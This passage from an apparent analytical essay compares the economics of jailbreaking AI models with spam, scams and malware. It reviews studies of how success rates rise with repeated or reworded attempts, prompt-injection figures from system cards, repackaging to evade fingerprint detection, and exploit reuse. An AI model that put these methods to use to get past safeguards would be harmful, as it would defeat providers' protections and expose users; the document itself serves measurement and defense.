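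Biroli fitted the model to runs of up to 100 attempts, and it predicted the results at 10,000. The tests covered five open language models with 3 to 9 billion parameters. Most of the tests added noise to the language model's internal representation of the text, which someone using a company's chatbot can't do, but a check with character-level changes supported the same structure. Other researchers had reported that the power law eventually gives way to exponential growth. Biroli thinks this may only be due to the limited number of requests in a test. Once a single request is left, the average follows that request's own exponential curve.

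### Attempts that are not really different

All of these formulas assume that each attempt is a new chance. Zhang, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Depth, Not Breadth*, found that some of their own early results broke this assumption. One of their attacks sent the same text every time, and they had set the target model to answer with almost no randomness, so its 100 attempts were in effect one attempt repeated. They increased the randomness, reran everything, and now recommend counting the distinct responses.

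Attackers can vary their attempts by changing the text of a request. In Hughes and colleagues' experiments on three models, 500 randomly altered versions of a request succeeded between 3.5 and 22 times as often as 500 copies of the original.

The defense can also cause results to vary between attempts. Zhang and colleagues tested a defense that asks the target model to judge each request before answering, so the verdict can change from one attempt to the next. On Google's Gemma-2-9B, it stopped 99.8% of individual attempts but let through 12 of 100 requests when an attacker had 100 attempts at each. A separate classifier stopped only 95.6% of attempts but let through 10 requests. If every request were equally hard to get through, then at those rates about 18 requests would get past the first defense and 99 would get past the classifier.

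The classifier failed mostly on a few requests because it always gives the same verdict on the same text. An attacker who resends a blocked text will be blocked again, so they have to change the text in a way that affects the verdict.

Zhang and colleagues also found that the attacker needed both craft and repetition to beat the self-judging defense. On Llama-3.1-8B, a crafted way of re-expressing the request worked on 4.7% of single attempts. With 100 attempts, it succeeded on 67% of requests, compared with 3% for 100 random character-level variations. Only 24% of requests produced specific, usable details, so the 67% figure overstates what an attacker would gain.

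### Success rates at unequal budgets

Which of two attacks succeeds more often can depend on how many attempts each gets. In *Fair ASR*, He, Wen and colleagues (2026) compared random character changes with TAP, a method in which an attacking AI model searches for better prompts. Against Llama-3.1-8B, TAP had a success rate of 60.5% after five attempts, compared with 43.5% for random changes. After 100 attempts, random changes had reached 96.0% and TAP 91.5%. Feng and colleagues saw a similar reversal on GPT-4.1-mini, where random changes overtook, at 15 attempts, an attack that was stronger on a single attempt. One method's rate after five attempts compared with another's after 100 is therefore weak evidence of which is better.

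More attempts also give the grader more chances to make a mistake. If a grading program wrongly flags 1% of harmless answers as harmful, it will report at least one false success for 63% of requests when each request is answered 100 times. Nguyen and colleagues sent 50 harmful requests to Llama 2 without any jailbreak, 100 times each. A grader that only checked for refusal phrases counted all 50 requests as successes, while one that judged the content counted 25.

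System cards now sometimes give success rates for several budgets. These figures for prompt injection come from cards for Anthropic's models.

| Model and test | After one attempt | After more attempts |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.5, older Gray Swan benchmark | 4.7% | 33.6% after 10, 63% after 100 |
| Claude Opus 4.6, operating a graphical interface | 17.8% | 78.6% after 200 |
| Claude Opus 4.8, newer benchmark | 0.5% | 5.5% after 15 |
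| Claude Opus 5, newer benchmark | 0.2% | 2.0% after 15 |

The Decoder's *Claude Opus 4.5 resists prompt injections better than rivals* is the source of the first row. If every attack had the same 4.7% chance of success, the success rate would have been 38% after 10 attempts and 99% after 100. A Beta distribution that matches the figures for 1 and 100 attempts reproduces the slower actual growth, but it predicts about 28% after 10 attempts, a little below the actual 33.6%.

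The success of repeated attacks on Opus 4.6 depended heavily on the setting. VentureBeat reported that added safeguards on the graphical interface lowered the chance that an attack would succeed within 200 attempts from 78.6% to 57.1%. In a restricted coding environment, the attack never worked in 200 attempts.

The newer benchmark has 28 scenarios and 1,130 attacks. According to TechFeed, it replaced the older one because Claude models had come close to the best possible score. Because the benchmarks differ, the low figures for Opus 4.8 and Opus 5 cannot be compared with those for Opus 4.5. The two newer models were tested on the same benchmark, and their figures show an improvement between them.

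Opus 5 also resisted every browser attack across 129 scenarios, as The Decoder's *Opus 5 may have solved browser-based prompt injection* reported. Zero successes in 129 scenarios is still compatible with a success rate of up to about 2% in similar scenarios, which would be enough for an attacker whose text reaches thousands of assistants. In September 2026, Anthropic described its next model, Claude Mythos 5.1, as its most robust yet on the external benchmark.

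VentureBeat compared four developers' safety documents from the spring of 2026 and found that only Anthropic showed how prompt injection success rises with repeated attempts. OpenAI gave a single score for GPT-5.5, but its September card for GPT-6 Astra included a figure for 15 attempts, the 8.5% from Gray Swan's tests.

### Counting what a success costs

Comparing methods at equal numbers of attempts is fairer, but some attempts require more model calls than others. He et al. use calls to the target model as the main budget and count calls to the attacker's own AI model separately. Within 100 target calls, random character changes broke an average of 81.3% of requests across five models, more than six of the seven AI-driven methods, without using an attacking model. The seventh method, which rewrites requests and embeds them in new scenarios, broke 98.7% with an average of 3.9 target calls,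 but made many calls to its own model. It suits an attacker with limited access to the target, while random changes suit one who can query the target freely.

A set of eight handwritten templates also did well, averaging 90.7%. He and colleagues count this as at most eight target calls per request, but their budget doesn't include the work a person did to invent the templates.

*Beyond Attack Success Rate* lowers the score of a success that takes extra calls, because each call gives the provider another chance to notice the attack. The reduction grows with the square of the number of extra calls, up to 20%, so the first few barely change the score and a success halfway through the budget loses only 5%. But the researchers didn't measure detection, and a real provider might ban an account after three calls or never.

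*Risk Under Pressure* (Ehghaghi, Ecsedi and colleagues, 2026) counts all the computing operations used in an attack, including those of the target model, any attacking model and the grader, and plots success against the total. Breaking half of the HarmBench requests on Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct took about 23 trillion operations with templates, 39 trillion with an attacking model that rewrites prompts, and 400 trillion with a search that uses the target's internal calculations. The search used about 17 times as many operations as the templates to reach that level, and it broke fewer requests within the limit of ten steps (73%, compared with 94% for the templates).

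The ten-step limit is a weakness of the comparison. Ten is very few for this kind of search, which *Beyond Attack Success Rate* ran for 250 steps, and too few to show how a volume attack performs over hundreds of attempts.

Counting operations can also make a larger model look safer than it is. The search needed 20 times as much computation to break half of the requests on the 7-billion-parameter Qwen model as on the 0.5-billion-parameter one. But the larger model has 14 times as many parameters, and each pass through it takes correspondingly more computation, so most of the increase would have occurred even if the search had needed no more steps. A jailbreaker who uses a company's chatbot pays the price the company charges for access, regardless of how much computation the model uses.

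None of these measures includes the cost of bans or people's time, but both can be added to the cost of an attempt. Suppose one failed attempt in 100 leads to a ban and a new account costs $20. Each failure then costs an extra 20 cents on average. In the earlier example, the next success on a request that has already survived 100 attempts would cost about $44 instead of $2.10. A minute of typing at the US minimum wage would add another 12 cents per attempt.

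Leaving bans out of the comparison understates the burden of high-volume attacks for anyone who needs an account. Leaving out labor understates the burden of handwritten attacks, because a template that took someone weeks to devise counts the same in these metrics as one that took a minute.

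## Spam: profit from one sale in twelve million messages

Email spam lets us test the cost condition with real numbers, because researchers have measured how many messages it took to make a sale. Spammers don't publish that figure, and sending spam to find it would have raised legal and ethical problems. Kanich, Kreibich and colleagues (2008) instead measured it in *Spamalytics* by quietly taking over part of an existing campaign.

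### Inside the Storm botnet

The campaign ran on Storm, a botnet, or network of infected computers that criminals could control remotely. Some of these computers, called workers, sent the emails. Others, called proxies, passed orders to the workers from a few servers that the botnet's owners probably ran. Each order contained email templates, a list of addresses, and lists of words and links to insert into the templates.

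The researchers infected eight of their own machines to turn them into proxies. As orders passed through these proxies to the workers, the researchers replaced the spammers' links with links to harmless copies of the spammers' websites that they ran themselves. People received the same spam they would have received anyway, except for the links. In March and April 2008, 75,869 workers connected to the eight proxies.

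The copied pharmacy site worked until the customer clicked "Checkout", then showed an error. The researchers counted each such click as a sale, though they couldn't know whether the customer would have paid. The other two campaigns spread Storm itself by offering software for viewing an electronic postcard. The researchers replaced that software with a harmless program that reported back when someone ran it, and counted each report as an infection.

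| Stage | Pharmacy | Postcard | April Fool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Messages addressed | 347,590,389 | 83,655,479 | 40,135,487 |
| Accepted by a mail server (estimate) | 82.7 million | 21.1 million | 10.1 million |
| Visits to the website | 10,522 | 3,827 | 2,721 |
| Attempted purchases or infections | 28 | 316 | 225 |
| Messages per success | 12.4 million | 265,000 | 178,000 |

The visit count excludes automated programs, such as those that security companies use to follow links in spam. Such programs made 87% of the page requests on the pharmacy site.

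The postcard campaign needed far fewer messages per success than the pharmacy, mainly because a larger share of its website visitors did what the spammers wanted. About one visitor in 12 ran the postcard program, while one in 376 tried to buy something from the pharmacy. The gap isn't surprising, since running a free program is a smaller step than paying a stranger about $100.

Most of the visitors probably came from poorly protected mail systems. In the researchers' test accounts, Gmail let about one pharmacy message in 14,600 into the inbox, and Hotmail let none through. Across the whole campaign, one message in 33,000 led to a visit. If every provider had filtered as well as Gmail, nearly half of the people who saw the email in their inbox would have had to click to produce that rate. Kanich and colleagues found many small mail domains with no effective protection. Few messages went to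 any one of them, but together they had many users.

### What the sales were worth

The 28 orders would have brought in $2,731.88 over 26 days (the source of the $2,800 used earlier). Because their proxies reached only about 1.5% of Storm's workers, the researchers scaled this figure up and estimated that the whole pharmacy campaign earned about $9,500 per active day, or $3.5 million in a year of continuous sending. The spammers probably had to give about half of that to the business that ran the store.

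Kanich and colleagues cite a price of just under $80 for having someone else send a million spam emails. Mailing a million letters would have cost between $250,000 and $1 million. Even at $80 per million, sending the pharmacy emails would have cost almost $28,000, about 20 times the spammers' half of the revenue. To break even, they needed a price of about $4 per million, so a charge of a thousandth of a cent per message, or $10 per million, would have made the campaign unprofitable.

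Storm nevertheless kept sending pharmacy spam. The researchers suggested that its owners were advertising the pharmacy themselves and so didn't pay the market price for sending spam. The pharmacy emails went to almost the same mix of email domains as the emails that spread Storm, which only the botnet's owners had a reason to send. If the researchers are right, the main expense was a fixed cost, which they guessed was about the pay of two or three good programmers.

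These figures are rough. With only 28 sales, the true rate could be anywhere from about one in 9 million to one in 19 million through chance alone. CCIED's *Spamalytics*, the project's summary page, warns against applying the rates to other campaigns. Still, the gap between $80 and $4 is wide enough to support the researchers' main economic conclusion, that profit margins may have been thin and may have left spammers vulnerable to new defenses.

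Other people bore most of the costs of spam. Rao and Reiley's *The Economics of Spam* (2012) estimated that spam cost American firms and consumers almost $20 billion a year, while spammers and the merchants they advertised took in about $200 million worldwide. That is about $100 of harm for every dollar of revenue, and the harm would be greater if it included other countries' costs. The revenue figure is uncertain. *Is SPAM a public policy problem?* (2012), a Digitopoly commentary on the paper, puts the benefit to spammers at around $300 million, which would lower the ratio to about 67 to 1.

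### Why better filters first meant more spam

Early spammers often ran their own online stores and handled everything from sending emails to shipping goods. Mail providers began blocking the addresses of computers known to send spam, so spammers switched to botnets, which gave them thousands of unblocked addresses. Providers also began filtering by content, so spammers wrote software that worded each message differently. When defenders blocked the advertised websites, spammers used throwaway domain names that redirected visitors to the real store. Rao and Reiley describe how the business became a specialized industry, with separate merchants, botnet operators and advertisers.

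So spammers became more sophisticated to keep sending email in volume. The software that varied the wording was expensive to develop but cost almost nothing to run on each additional email. It also gave each copy a separate chance of passing the filter, whereas identical copies would have tended to fail together.

According to Kanich and colleagues, content filters also led spammers to send more messages. Kanich and colleagues don't measure this effect, but a simple model shows how it can happen. Suppose a spammer earns $100 for every million people who see a message, and nothing more when someone sees a second copy. Sending a million messages costs $4. The spammer can't tell which copies got through, so they keep sending more to each address as long as they expect the next one to earn more than it costs.

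| Chance that a copy passes the filter | Copies worth sending to each address | People reached | Profit per million addresses |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 2 | 99% | $91 |
| 50% | 4 | 94% | $78 |
| 20% | 8 | 83% | $51 |
| 10% | 9 | 61% | $25 |
| 5% | 5 | 23% | $3 |
| 3% | 0 | 0% | $0 |

As the filter improves from letting through 90% of copies to only 10%, spam volume more than quadruples, even though the spammer's profit falls by almost three quarters. Volume drops only when the filter is so good that another copy is hardly worth sending. A rise in attacks can therefore be a sign that a defense is working.

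The model's numbers are invented, but spammers did email some addresses more than once. The 347.6 million pharmacy emails went to 213.8 million different addresses. Some of the repetition may just reflect careless address lists.

### Cheap emails that select people for costly attention

A pharmacy spammer does no extra work for each customer, because the website takes the order. In a "Nigerian" scam, the scammer offers the victim a share of a fortune and eventually asks for money. Sending the first email costs almost nothing, but the scammer then has to write at length to everyone who replies, and sometimes call them. Most of these people eventually realize that it is a scam.

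Herley's *Why do Nigerian Scammers Say They are from Nigeria?* asks why the scammers' emails are so implausible. On a website that collects them, 51% of the emails mentioned Nigeria and another 34% mentioned other West African countries, although many people associate Nigeria with scams. Herley argues that the wording puts off people who would reply but never pay, so only the most gullible write back and the scammer spends time only on them.

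Suppose each person who replies but doesn't pay costs the scammer $20 in time, and each one who pays brings a net gain of $2,000. A plausible email draws 2,000 replies, and 12 of those people pay. The scammer gains $24,000 from them but spends $39,760 on the others, for a loss of $15,760. A far-fetched email draws only 100 replies, and 8 of those people pay, but it makes a profit of $14,160 because the scammer spends only $1,840 on the others.

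Herley writes the general condition for attacking everyone profitably as

d > C / (G + C)

where d is the share of people who would yield a profit, C is the cost of an attempt and G is the net gain from a success. If one person in 100 is a viable victim, a success has to bring in more than 99 times the cost of an attempt. Otherwise, the scammer has to be selective, which, as described earlier, gets harder as victims get rarer. In one of Herley's examples, the attacker can tell a viable victim from someone else 90% of the time when comparing two people, and a success is worth nine times the cost of an attempt. If one person in ten is viable, the most profitable strategy is to attack 82% of the viable people and 18% of the rest. If only one in 100 is viable, the best strategy reaches just 34% of the viable people. Victims have become ten times rarer, but the number of successful attacks has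 fallen by a factor of 24.

This also suggests that replying to scammers with feigned interest is a defense. People known as scam-baiters already do this to waste scammers' time. Each fake victim makes real ones harder to find, so a modest number of fake victims could greatly reduce a scammer's profits.

Herley's explanation fits the emails, but it is an inference from their wording, and Herley didn't test whether a more plausible email would earn less. Some scammers may just copy old texts. The explanation also depends on the cost of the correspondence. In the example above, the plausible email becomes more profitable if a wasted correspondence costs less than about $4. A scammer who used a language model to write the replies might get the cost below that, and would then have little reason to mention Nigeria.

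### The few banks behind the sales

A spammer can respond to a better filter by sending more emails, but that doesn't help if no bank will process the customers' payments. In *Click Trajectories*, Levchenko, Pitsillidis and colleagues looked for the part of the spam business that would be hardest to replace. They collected nearly a billion links from spam over three months in 2010 and worked out which businesses ran the stores selling medicines, imitation luxury goods and software. They then attempted 120 purchases. Banks authorized 76 of them, 56 went through and 49 led to a delivery.

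Spammers had many companies to choose from for domain names and web hosting, and the researchers found no clear bottleneck among the suppliers of the goods. But only 13 banks handled the 76 authorized purchases. One Azerbaijani bank handled over 60% of the researchers' purchases, according to ICIR, the Berkeley internet research center that hosts the project's page. The concentration was even greater when weighted by the amount of spam. Three banks, in Azerbaijan, Latvia, and St. Kitts and Nevis, handled payments for 95% of spam, according to Virus Bulletin's *95% of spam monetized through three banks* (2011).

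A bank is hard to replace because it takes on a risk. If a customer disputes a charge and the store has disappeared, the store's bank has to cover the loss. Many banks therefore refuse risky businesses, and those that accept them commonly hold back 10% of the revenue for three to six months. According to *Priceless* (McCoy, Dharmdasani and colleagues, 2012), a store can replace a domain name in minutes for a few dollars, but if it loses its bank, it can lose hundreds of thousands of dollars in held-back revenue and spend weeks finding another.

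Companies whose products the stores were counterfeiting began to exploit this weakness by buying goods from the stores. The purchases allowed Visa or MasterCard to identify the bank behind each sale and threaten it with fines. In 2011, Visa also explicitly classed online pharmacies as high-risk and raised its fines. McCoy and colleagues followed 40 of the businesses behind the stores over two years. A focused campaign by software makers devastated card sales of counterfeit software. Efforts against the pharmacies were less careful and had smaller effects, but some businesses closed, and others turned to riskier ways of taking payment or completed fewer orders.

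The stores that survived adapted, and by 2016 new intermediaries were selling "bullet-proof" card processing to sellers of counterfeits (McCoy, 2016). But customers may not follow a seller to a new payment method. *Undermining Cybercrime* (Pandey, Brunt and McCoy, 2017) studied the leaked records of a service that knocked websites offline for a fee. When the service lost access to PayPal, it turned to Bitcoin, but customers who had paid by conventional means were unlikely to switch.

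### What carries over to AI systems

Some attacks on AI models also depend on customers. Someone who sells access to a jailbroken model has to collect payments, so a payment company that cuts them off can hurt their business in a way that a better safeguard might not. But this doesn't affect a jailbreaker who wants an answer for personal use, because they have no customers.

A jailbreaker may also need only one success, while the pharmacy campaign's 28 sales were far too few to cover the market price of sending the emails. Low yields therefore deter the jailbreaker less. The filter model also applies differently, because a jailbreaker sees each answer and can stop at the first good one, while a spammer doesn't know who has seen the message and wastes copies on people who have. A stronger safeguard therefore leads to more attempts for each good answer, until the jailbreaker gives up.

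Another difference is that Storm's owners sent their emails from other people's computers and lost little when one was blocked, while the cost of a ban to a jailbreaker depends on the price of a new account. Slides from ICIR describe how researchers bought about 120,000 fake Twitter accounts for around $5,000, or four cents each, then helped Twitter detect millions of similar accounts. Immediately afterward, 90% of newly bought accounts were already suspended when they arrived, but two weeks later the figure was down to 50%, and the sellers hadn't changed their prices.

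Accounts for AI models may cost much more than four cents each, but even that price would have mattered to a spammer. If each account lasted for 100 messages, accounts would add about $400 to the cost of a million messages, and the pharmacy campaign could afford only $4. On the same assumptions, a jailbreaker who needs 1,000 attempts would pay about 40 cents for ten accounts. To deter someone who wants a single answer, bans would have to come much sooner or accounts would have to be much harder to replace.

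An attacker can use prompt injection without an account with the AI company, but may still depend on a bank. An attacker who uses hidden text to make assistants send money needs somewhere to receive it, and a bank may be able to stop the payment even after every safeguard on the assistant has failed. A bank can't stop an attack that makes assistants send private documents instead, because no payment is involved.

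## Malware: old exploits reused and endlessly repackaged

Spammers used software to word each copy of an email differently so that filters wouldn't recognize it. People who write malware (malicious software) do much the same, turning one program into thousands of files that look different. They also get volume by reusing exploits, which are code that takes advantage of a vulnerability, or security flaw, in other software. Once someone has written an exploit, they can use it on every machine that has the flaw.

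### Why fingerprint matching rewards repackaging

A simple way to detect malware is by its fingerprint, a short string calculated from a file's contents. When a security company finds a malicious file, it adds the fingerprint to a list, and its customers' computers block any file that matches. Changing a single byte of the file produces a completely different fingerprint.

Attackers get around lists of known malware fingerprints with packers, tools that typically compress or encrypt a program and add code to restore it when it runs. The packed program does what it did before, but its new fingerprint isn't on the list. The security company has to find the new file before it can block it, and by then the attacker may have made another.

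Suppose a program infects 1,000 computers a day, and a security company takes a day to find each new file and block its fingerprint. An attacker who never repackages the program infects about 1,000 computers. One who repackages it daily infects 30,000 in a month, using 30 files. One who makes a new file for every computer also infects 30,000, but blocking one file's fingerprint never protects another computer. The company also finds 30,000 new files instead of 30, although they all contain the same program.

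### How often malware sellers repackaged

For *Measuring Pay-per-Install*, Caballero, Grier and colleagues infiltrated four services that install other criminals' malware for a fee. They wrote programs that imitated the services' download software and used them to collect more than a million files between August 2010 and February 2011. A thousand installations cost $100 to $180 in the countries with the highest demand, such as the US and the UK, and $7 to $8 in those with the lowest.

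In August 2010, the services' clients repackaged the average malware family at least once every 11 days. For the ten families the researchers downloaded most often, the average was 6.5 days, and half changed at least every 2.2 days. A fake antivirus program called Securitysuite changed more than twice a day and went through 100 versions that month, while another program didn't change at all. One service, Zlob, had fully automated repackaging for the download software it gave its partners. The researchers requested that software 27 times in a row and received 27 working files of the same size, each with a different fingerprint.

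Repackaging does much less to hide a program's behavior. Caballero and colleagues also wrote rules that recognized malware by its network traffic. The rules for August's malware identified 92% of that month's downloads, 86% of September's and 77% of October's. However, they identified only 36% of August's distinct files. One unfamiliar program can account for many of the missed files if its owner repackages it often.

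### What one day's new files contained

*A Close Look at a Daily Dataset of Malware Samples* (Ugarte-Pedrero, Graziano and Balzarotti, 2018) examines the files that a large security company received from malware-sharing services on November 18, 2015. The company received 1,261,882 files with fingerprints it had not seen before. The researchers focused on 172,612 Windows programs and used antivirus labels to sort them into families.

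| Family | Files | Share of the Windows programs |
|---|---|---|
| Allaple | 54,097 | 31.3% |
| Virut | 16,328 | 9.5% |
| The next eight families | 20,602 | 11.9% |
| The other 1,047 families | 27,578 | 16.0% |
| No family identified | 54,007 | 31.3% |

Allaple and Virut, which together made up 41% of the programs, were both more than ten years old. Allaple is a worm that makes many different copies of itself on each computer it infects. Virut inserts itself into ordinary programs, so every program it infects becomes a new malicious file. Both could therefore keep producing new files without anyone repackaging them, long after their creators had lost interest.

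The researchers deliberately chose a busy day, and the sharing services show which files are circulating but not how many computers they infect. Still, the figures show that a count of new files is a poor measure of attackers' inventiveness. The company counted a file as new if its fingerprint was new, and repackaging a file changes its fingerprint. Counts of jailbreak attempts can mislead in the same way. If a provider blocks the exact wording of a prompt, people have a reason to reword it, and the number of distinct prompts then depends on how easily they can reword it.

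The volume of old malware can also hide new attacks. After automated filtering, about 26,000 of the Windows programs still needed manual review. Ugarte-Pedrero and colleagues estimated that only 5,400 to 7,600 of these were working malware, and that even a cursory look at the files would take about 900 hours. They also cite earlier research on malware from sophisticated targeted attacks. Most of those files had been in researchers' collections for months or years before anyone discovered the attacks. A targeted attacker can therefore benefit from the volume of malware that other criminals produce, even with no connection to them.

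### When a new exploit is worth building

Repackaging a program doesn't change the vulnerability it exploits. Patching the vulnerability stops every repackaged version, but it can take more than six months for 90% of vulnerable computers to get the patch. Allodi and colleagues base their theory on this delay. They call attackers "work-averse", meaning attackers won't build a new exploit while an old one still works well enough.

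In their model, an exploit initially works on a share θ of N machines, and owners install patches at a rate λ. After time t, the number of machines still vulnerable is

N × θ × e^(−λt)

Building an exploit has a large fixed cost, but repackaging the malware that carries it takes minutes, so the model treats the cost of keeping an exploit in use as negligible. A new exploit is valuable mainly for the machines that the old one can't reach. The attacker therefore waits longer to add a new exploit if it is expensive, and adds it sooner if it reaches many more machines or if each machine is worth more.

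Suppose a new exploit costs $20,000 to build and an infected machine is worth 15 cents, within the range pay-per-install services charged for US computers. An exploit for a second flaw in a software version the attacker can already break into adds almost no machines, because updating to a new version usually fixes both flaws. An exploit for a different version that runs on 300,000 other machines could bring in up to $45,000. The model therefore predicts that mass attackers will use one exploit per software version, prefer flaws that are easy to exploit and be slow to adopt new exploits.

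Allodi and colleagues tested this on data the security company Symantec collected from more than a million computers for up to three years. The "two million attack signatures" in their title are 2,324,500 records of pairs of attacks. Each record shows which vulnerabilities the attackers used and the time between the two attacks. Symantec's software recognized all these attacks with just 1,573 different signatures, or detection patterns.

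When a computer was attacked twice, the second attack usually used the same vulnerability as the first. An attack on a new vulnerability became more likely only after about 800 days. When the attacks were 1,000 days apart, about 20% still used the same exploit. *The Work-Averse Attacker Model* (Allodi and Massacci, 2015), an earlier version of the research, similarly found that an exploit lasts about two years before another replaces it.

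Attackers used two different vulnerabilities in Internet Explorer 7, although the model predicts only one. This is the clearest exception, but it supports the theory because one of the exploits took almost no work to build. Its code was essentially the other's, rearranged and with different variable names.

The results for server software were unclear, and the regressions explained only about 10% of the variation in how many machines were attacked. The data also can't show which attacks came from the same person. Exploits might last so long because only a few people can write them. Allodi and colleagues think this is unlikely because many competing sellers trade exploits on underground markets, but they can't rule it out.

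Their model also depends on repackaging staying easy. If defenders widely adopted a method that caught every variant of an attack, old exploits would stop working sooner and attackers would have more reason to build new ones.

### Many more known flaws, few of them exploited

The number of known vulnerabilities has risen sharply in 2026 as AI models have become good at finding them. Epoch AI's *Cyber vulnerabilities* (2026) counts 17,004 published in October, four times as many as a year earlier. The year's total passed 100,000 in November (Abdullahi, *2026 CVEs Pass 100,000*, 2026). If attackers exploited every flaw they could, attacks on new flaws should have risen about as fast.

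The number of vulnerabilities known to be exploited has risen much more slowly than the number published. In *State of Exploitation 1H-2026*, Garrity (2026), of the security company VulnCheck, counted 495 vulnerabilities that became known to be exploited in the first half of the year. That equals 1.4% of the number published in the same period, though some of the 495 had been published earlier. The ratio peaked at 2.7% in late 2023. Of 1,061 vulnerabilities credited to AI-assisted discovery, attackers had exploited 14, or 1.3%. Hinton (2026) reports in *Vulnerability Counts Doubled. Exploited Flaws Rose 37%, Talos Says* that the number of published flaws had risen 105% in a year by October, while additions to the US government's list of exploited flaws had risen 37%.

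Other estimates of the share of flaws that attackers exploit are higher. *Handling the CVE Flood With EPSS* (Mertens, 2026) puts it at about 5–7%. Estimates depend on what counts as exploitation and whether anyone notices it. Attackers may also still start using flaws published this year.

Public exploit code doesn't seem to be enough to make attackers use a flaw. According to VulnCheck (2026), such code existed for more than 10,000 of the vulnerabilities from 2025. But by the end of the year, attackers had exploited only about 1% of that year's vulnerabilities, or roughly 480 by Epoch AI's count. Even if all 480 had public code, more than 95% of the flaws with public code remained unexploited. Some of the code was AI-generated and didn't work, but we would also expect this pattern if attackers already have exploits that work well enough.

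The evidence on speed fits the theory less well. Garrity found that the median time from a vulnerability's publication to its first known exploitation fell from 120 days in 2025 to 80 days in early 2026. *71% of vulnerability exploitation starts within a week of disclosure* (Pogorelec, 2026) describes an even faster pace, reported by the security company Rapid7 for the third quarter. These figures cover only exploited flaws and measure the time to the first attack, while the 800 days describe how long attackers in general keep using old flaws. Some attackers can move quickly while most keep using the exploits they already have.

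Symantec's older data already showed both patterns. In *Before We Knew It*, Bilge and Dumitras (2012) found that 42% of the vulnerabilities used by malware were first exploited within 30 days of disclosure.

### From a secret exploit to a mass attack

In a zero-day attack, attackers use a vulnerability before the public knows about it. To find such attacks, Bilge and Dumitras searched the download histories of 11 million computers for files that antivirus companies had since identified as malicious. They found 18 vulnerabilities that attackers had used before disclosure between 2008 and 2011, including 11 that nobody had previously linked to zero-day attacks. The attacks went on for an average of 312 days before disclosure.

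Most of the attacks affected few computers. Fifteen of the 18 vulnerabilities affected at most 102 of the 11 million computers each, and four of those 15 affected only one. The other three affected about 20,000, 450,000 and 1.5 million.

Prices help explain why attackers used most of these exploits sparingly. According to Bilge and Dumitras, a new vulnerability sold for between $5,000 and $250,000 in 2012, and exploits for popular systems could cost more than $100,000. The price depended partly on how long the flaw stayed secret. Some security companies also bought exploits to build protection against them, but they paid at most $10,000.

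At 15 cents per infected computer, an attacker would have to infect about 667,000 computers to recover $100,000, and an attack that large would be hard to keep secret. Someone who wants one company's secrets may need to infect only one computer, and those secrets may be worth far more than $100,000. Paying for secrecy therefore makes sense in a targeted attack, but seldom in a mass attack.

Once a vulnerability is public, other attackers can copy the exploit from a captured file or study the patch to find out what it fixes. They do almost none of the original work, and the exploit still works on every computer whose owner hasn't installed the patch. *Towards Realistic Threat Modeling* (2018) calls attacks "commodified" when people can launch them with existing tools.

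Disclosure also changes the original attacker's incentives. Before disclosure, every use risks exposing the exploit, just as using an unpublished jailbreak may lead the provider to block it. Afterward, the secret is out and the exploit loses value with every patched computer, so the attacker has reason to use it quickly and widely. Some attackers seem to have anticipated this. In 2011, the exploit file used to break into the security company RSA went to 15 organizations in the two weeks before the vulnerability became public. In 2004, the Witty worm appeared less than 48 hours after the disclosure of the flaw it used, so some people suspected that its author had held back a working exploit until a patch was imminent.

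Bilge and Dumitras found that after disclosure, the number of attacks on these vulnerabilities grew by between 2 and 100,000 times, and the number of different malicious files by between 183 and 85,000 times. They doubt that repackaging alone could explain these increases and think other malware authors were reusing the exploits.

Part of the growth in attacks may come from a change in how the researchers counted them. Before disclosure they counted downloads of the malicious files, and afterward they counted antivirus detections. This change could plausibly explain a twofold increase, but hardly a 100,000-fold one. Their method also missed 24 of the 31 zero-day vulnerabilities that Symantec's analysts reported for the same years, partly because some of the malware changed its fingerprint and some attacks had very few targets. There were therefore more secret exploits than the 18 they found.

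A public jailbreak is just as easy to copy, though a company that runs its own model can block it for everyone at once. Models that people can download are more like unpatched computers. The developer can release a safer version but can't change the copies people already have, so the jailbreak may keep working on those indefinitely.

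## What records of real jailbreak attempts show

If jailbreakers limit their effort as malware writers do, most real attempts should be simple or copied, and few people should be inventing new methods. Evidence on this comes from chatbot conversations, prompts that people share online and public contests.

### Jailbreaks that read like ordinary conversation

*Mass-Scale Analysis of In-the-Wild Conversations Reveals Complexity Bounds on LLM Jailbreaking* (Creo, Castro Fernandez and Cebrian, 2025) combined six public collections totaling 2,224,629 conversations. Almost 90% came from LMSYS and WildChat, two records of everyday chatbot use. The rest included conversations from two events at the hacker conference DEF CON, where people tried to make AI models misbehave, and from ShareGPT, a site where users posted their own ChatGPT conversations.

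The researchers used software that scores text for toxicity to sort the conversations. They counted a conversation as a successful jailbreak if both the user's and the model's messages were toxic (36,288 conversations), as an unsuccessful one if only the user's were (73,941), and as normal otherwise. They then measured the complexity of the users' messages in a sample of 103,981 conversations, using 12 measures that included length, readability and variety of vocabulary.

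To compare the groups, they used a statistic called Cliff's delta. Suppose we pick one message from a jailbreak and one from a normal conversation at random. For any measure, delta is

δ = P(the jailbreak message scores higher) − P(the normal message scores higher)

For length, delta is 1 if every jailbreak message is longer than every normal one, and −1 if every jailbreak message is shorter. It is 0 if a jailbreak message is equally likely to be longer or shorter than a normal one. Creo and colleagues treat values between −0.15 and 0.15 as negligible.

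Across 36 comparisons, one for each measure and each pair of groups, the average delta was 0.016. Ignoring ties, a delta of that size means that a message from one group has a 50.8% chance of scoring higher than a message from the other. Individually, 33 of the 36 deltas were negligible, so the average hides few, if any, large differences in opposite directions.

The other three were small differences between successful jailbreaks and normal conversations. Jailbreak messages tended to be longer (δ = 0.20), so a random one would be longer than a random normal message about 60% of the time. They also tended to be slightly simpler, with a less varied vocabulary (−0.18) and a lower score on a measure based on how much software can compress the text (−0.16). All three results may largely reflect length, since longer texts tend to repeat more words.

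### A ceiling on skill, or no reason to try harder

Creo and colleagues conclude that jailbreakers are "stuck" at a level of complexity close to that of normal conversation, perhaps because of limits on people's thinking or language. They found that jailbreak attempts from specialist communities were about as complex as those from the general public. In WildChat, the complexity of users' messages hardly changed over time, while ChatGPT's replies became less toxic in June 2023 and mostly stayed that way. None of the complexity measures followed a power law, which they take as a sign that complexity doesn't grow without limit. If they are right, developers can catch up with ordinary users, and the main danger is that researchers publish jailbreaks more sophisticated than users would devise.

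The labels are a weak point in this argument. Someone who swears at a chatbot counts as an unsuccessful jailbreaker, while someone who politely talks a model into explaining how to build a weapon may count as having a normal conversation. Mislabeling also makes differences look smaller. If half of the supposed jailbreaks were normal conversations, a true delta of 0.40 would show up as 0.20.

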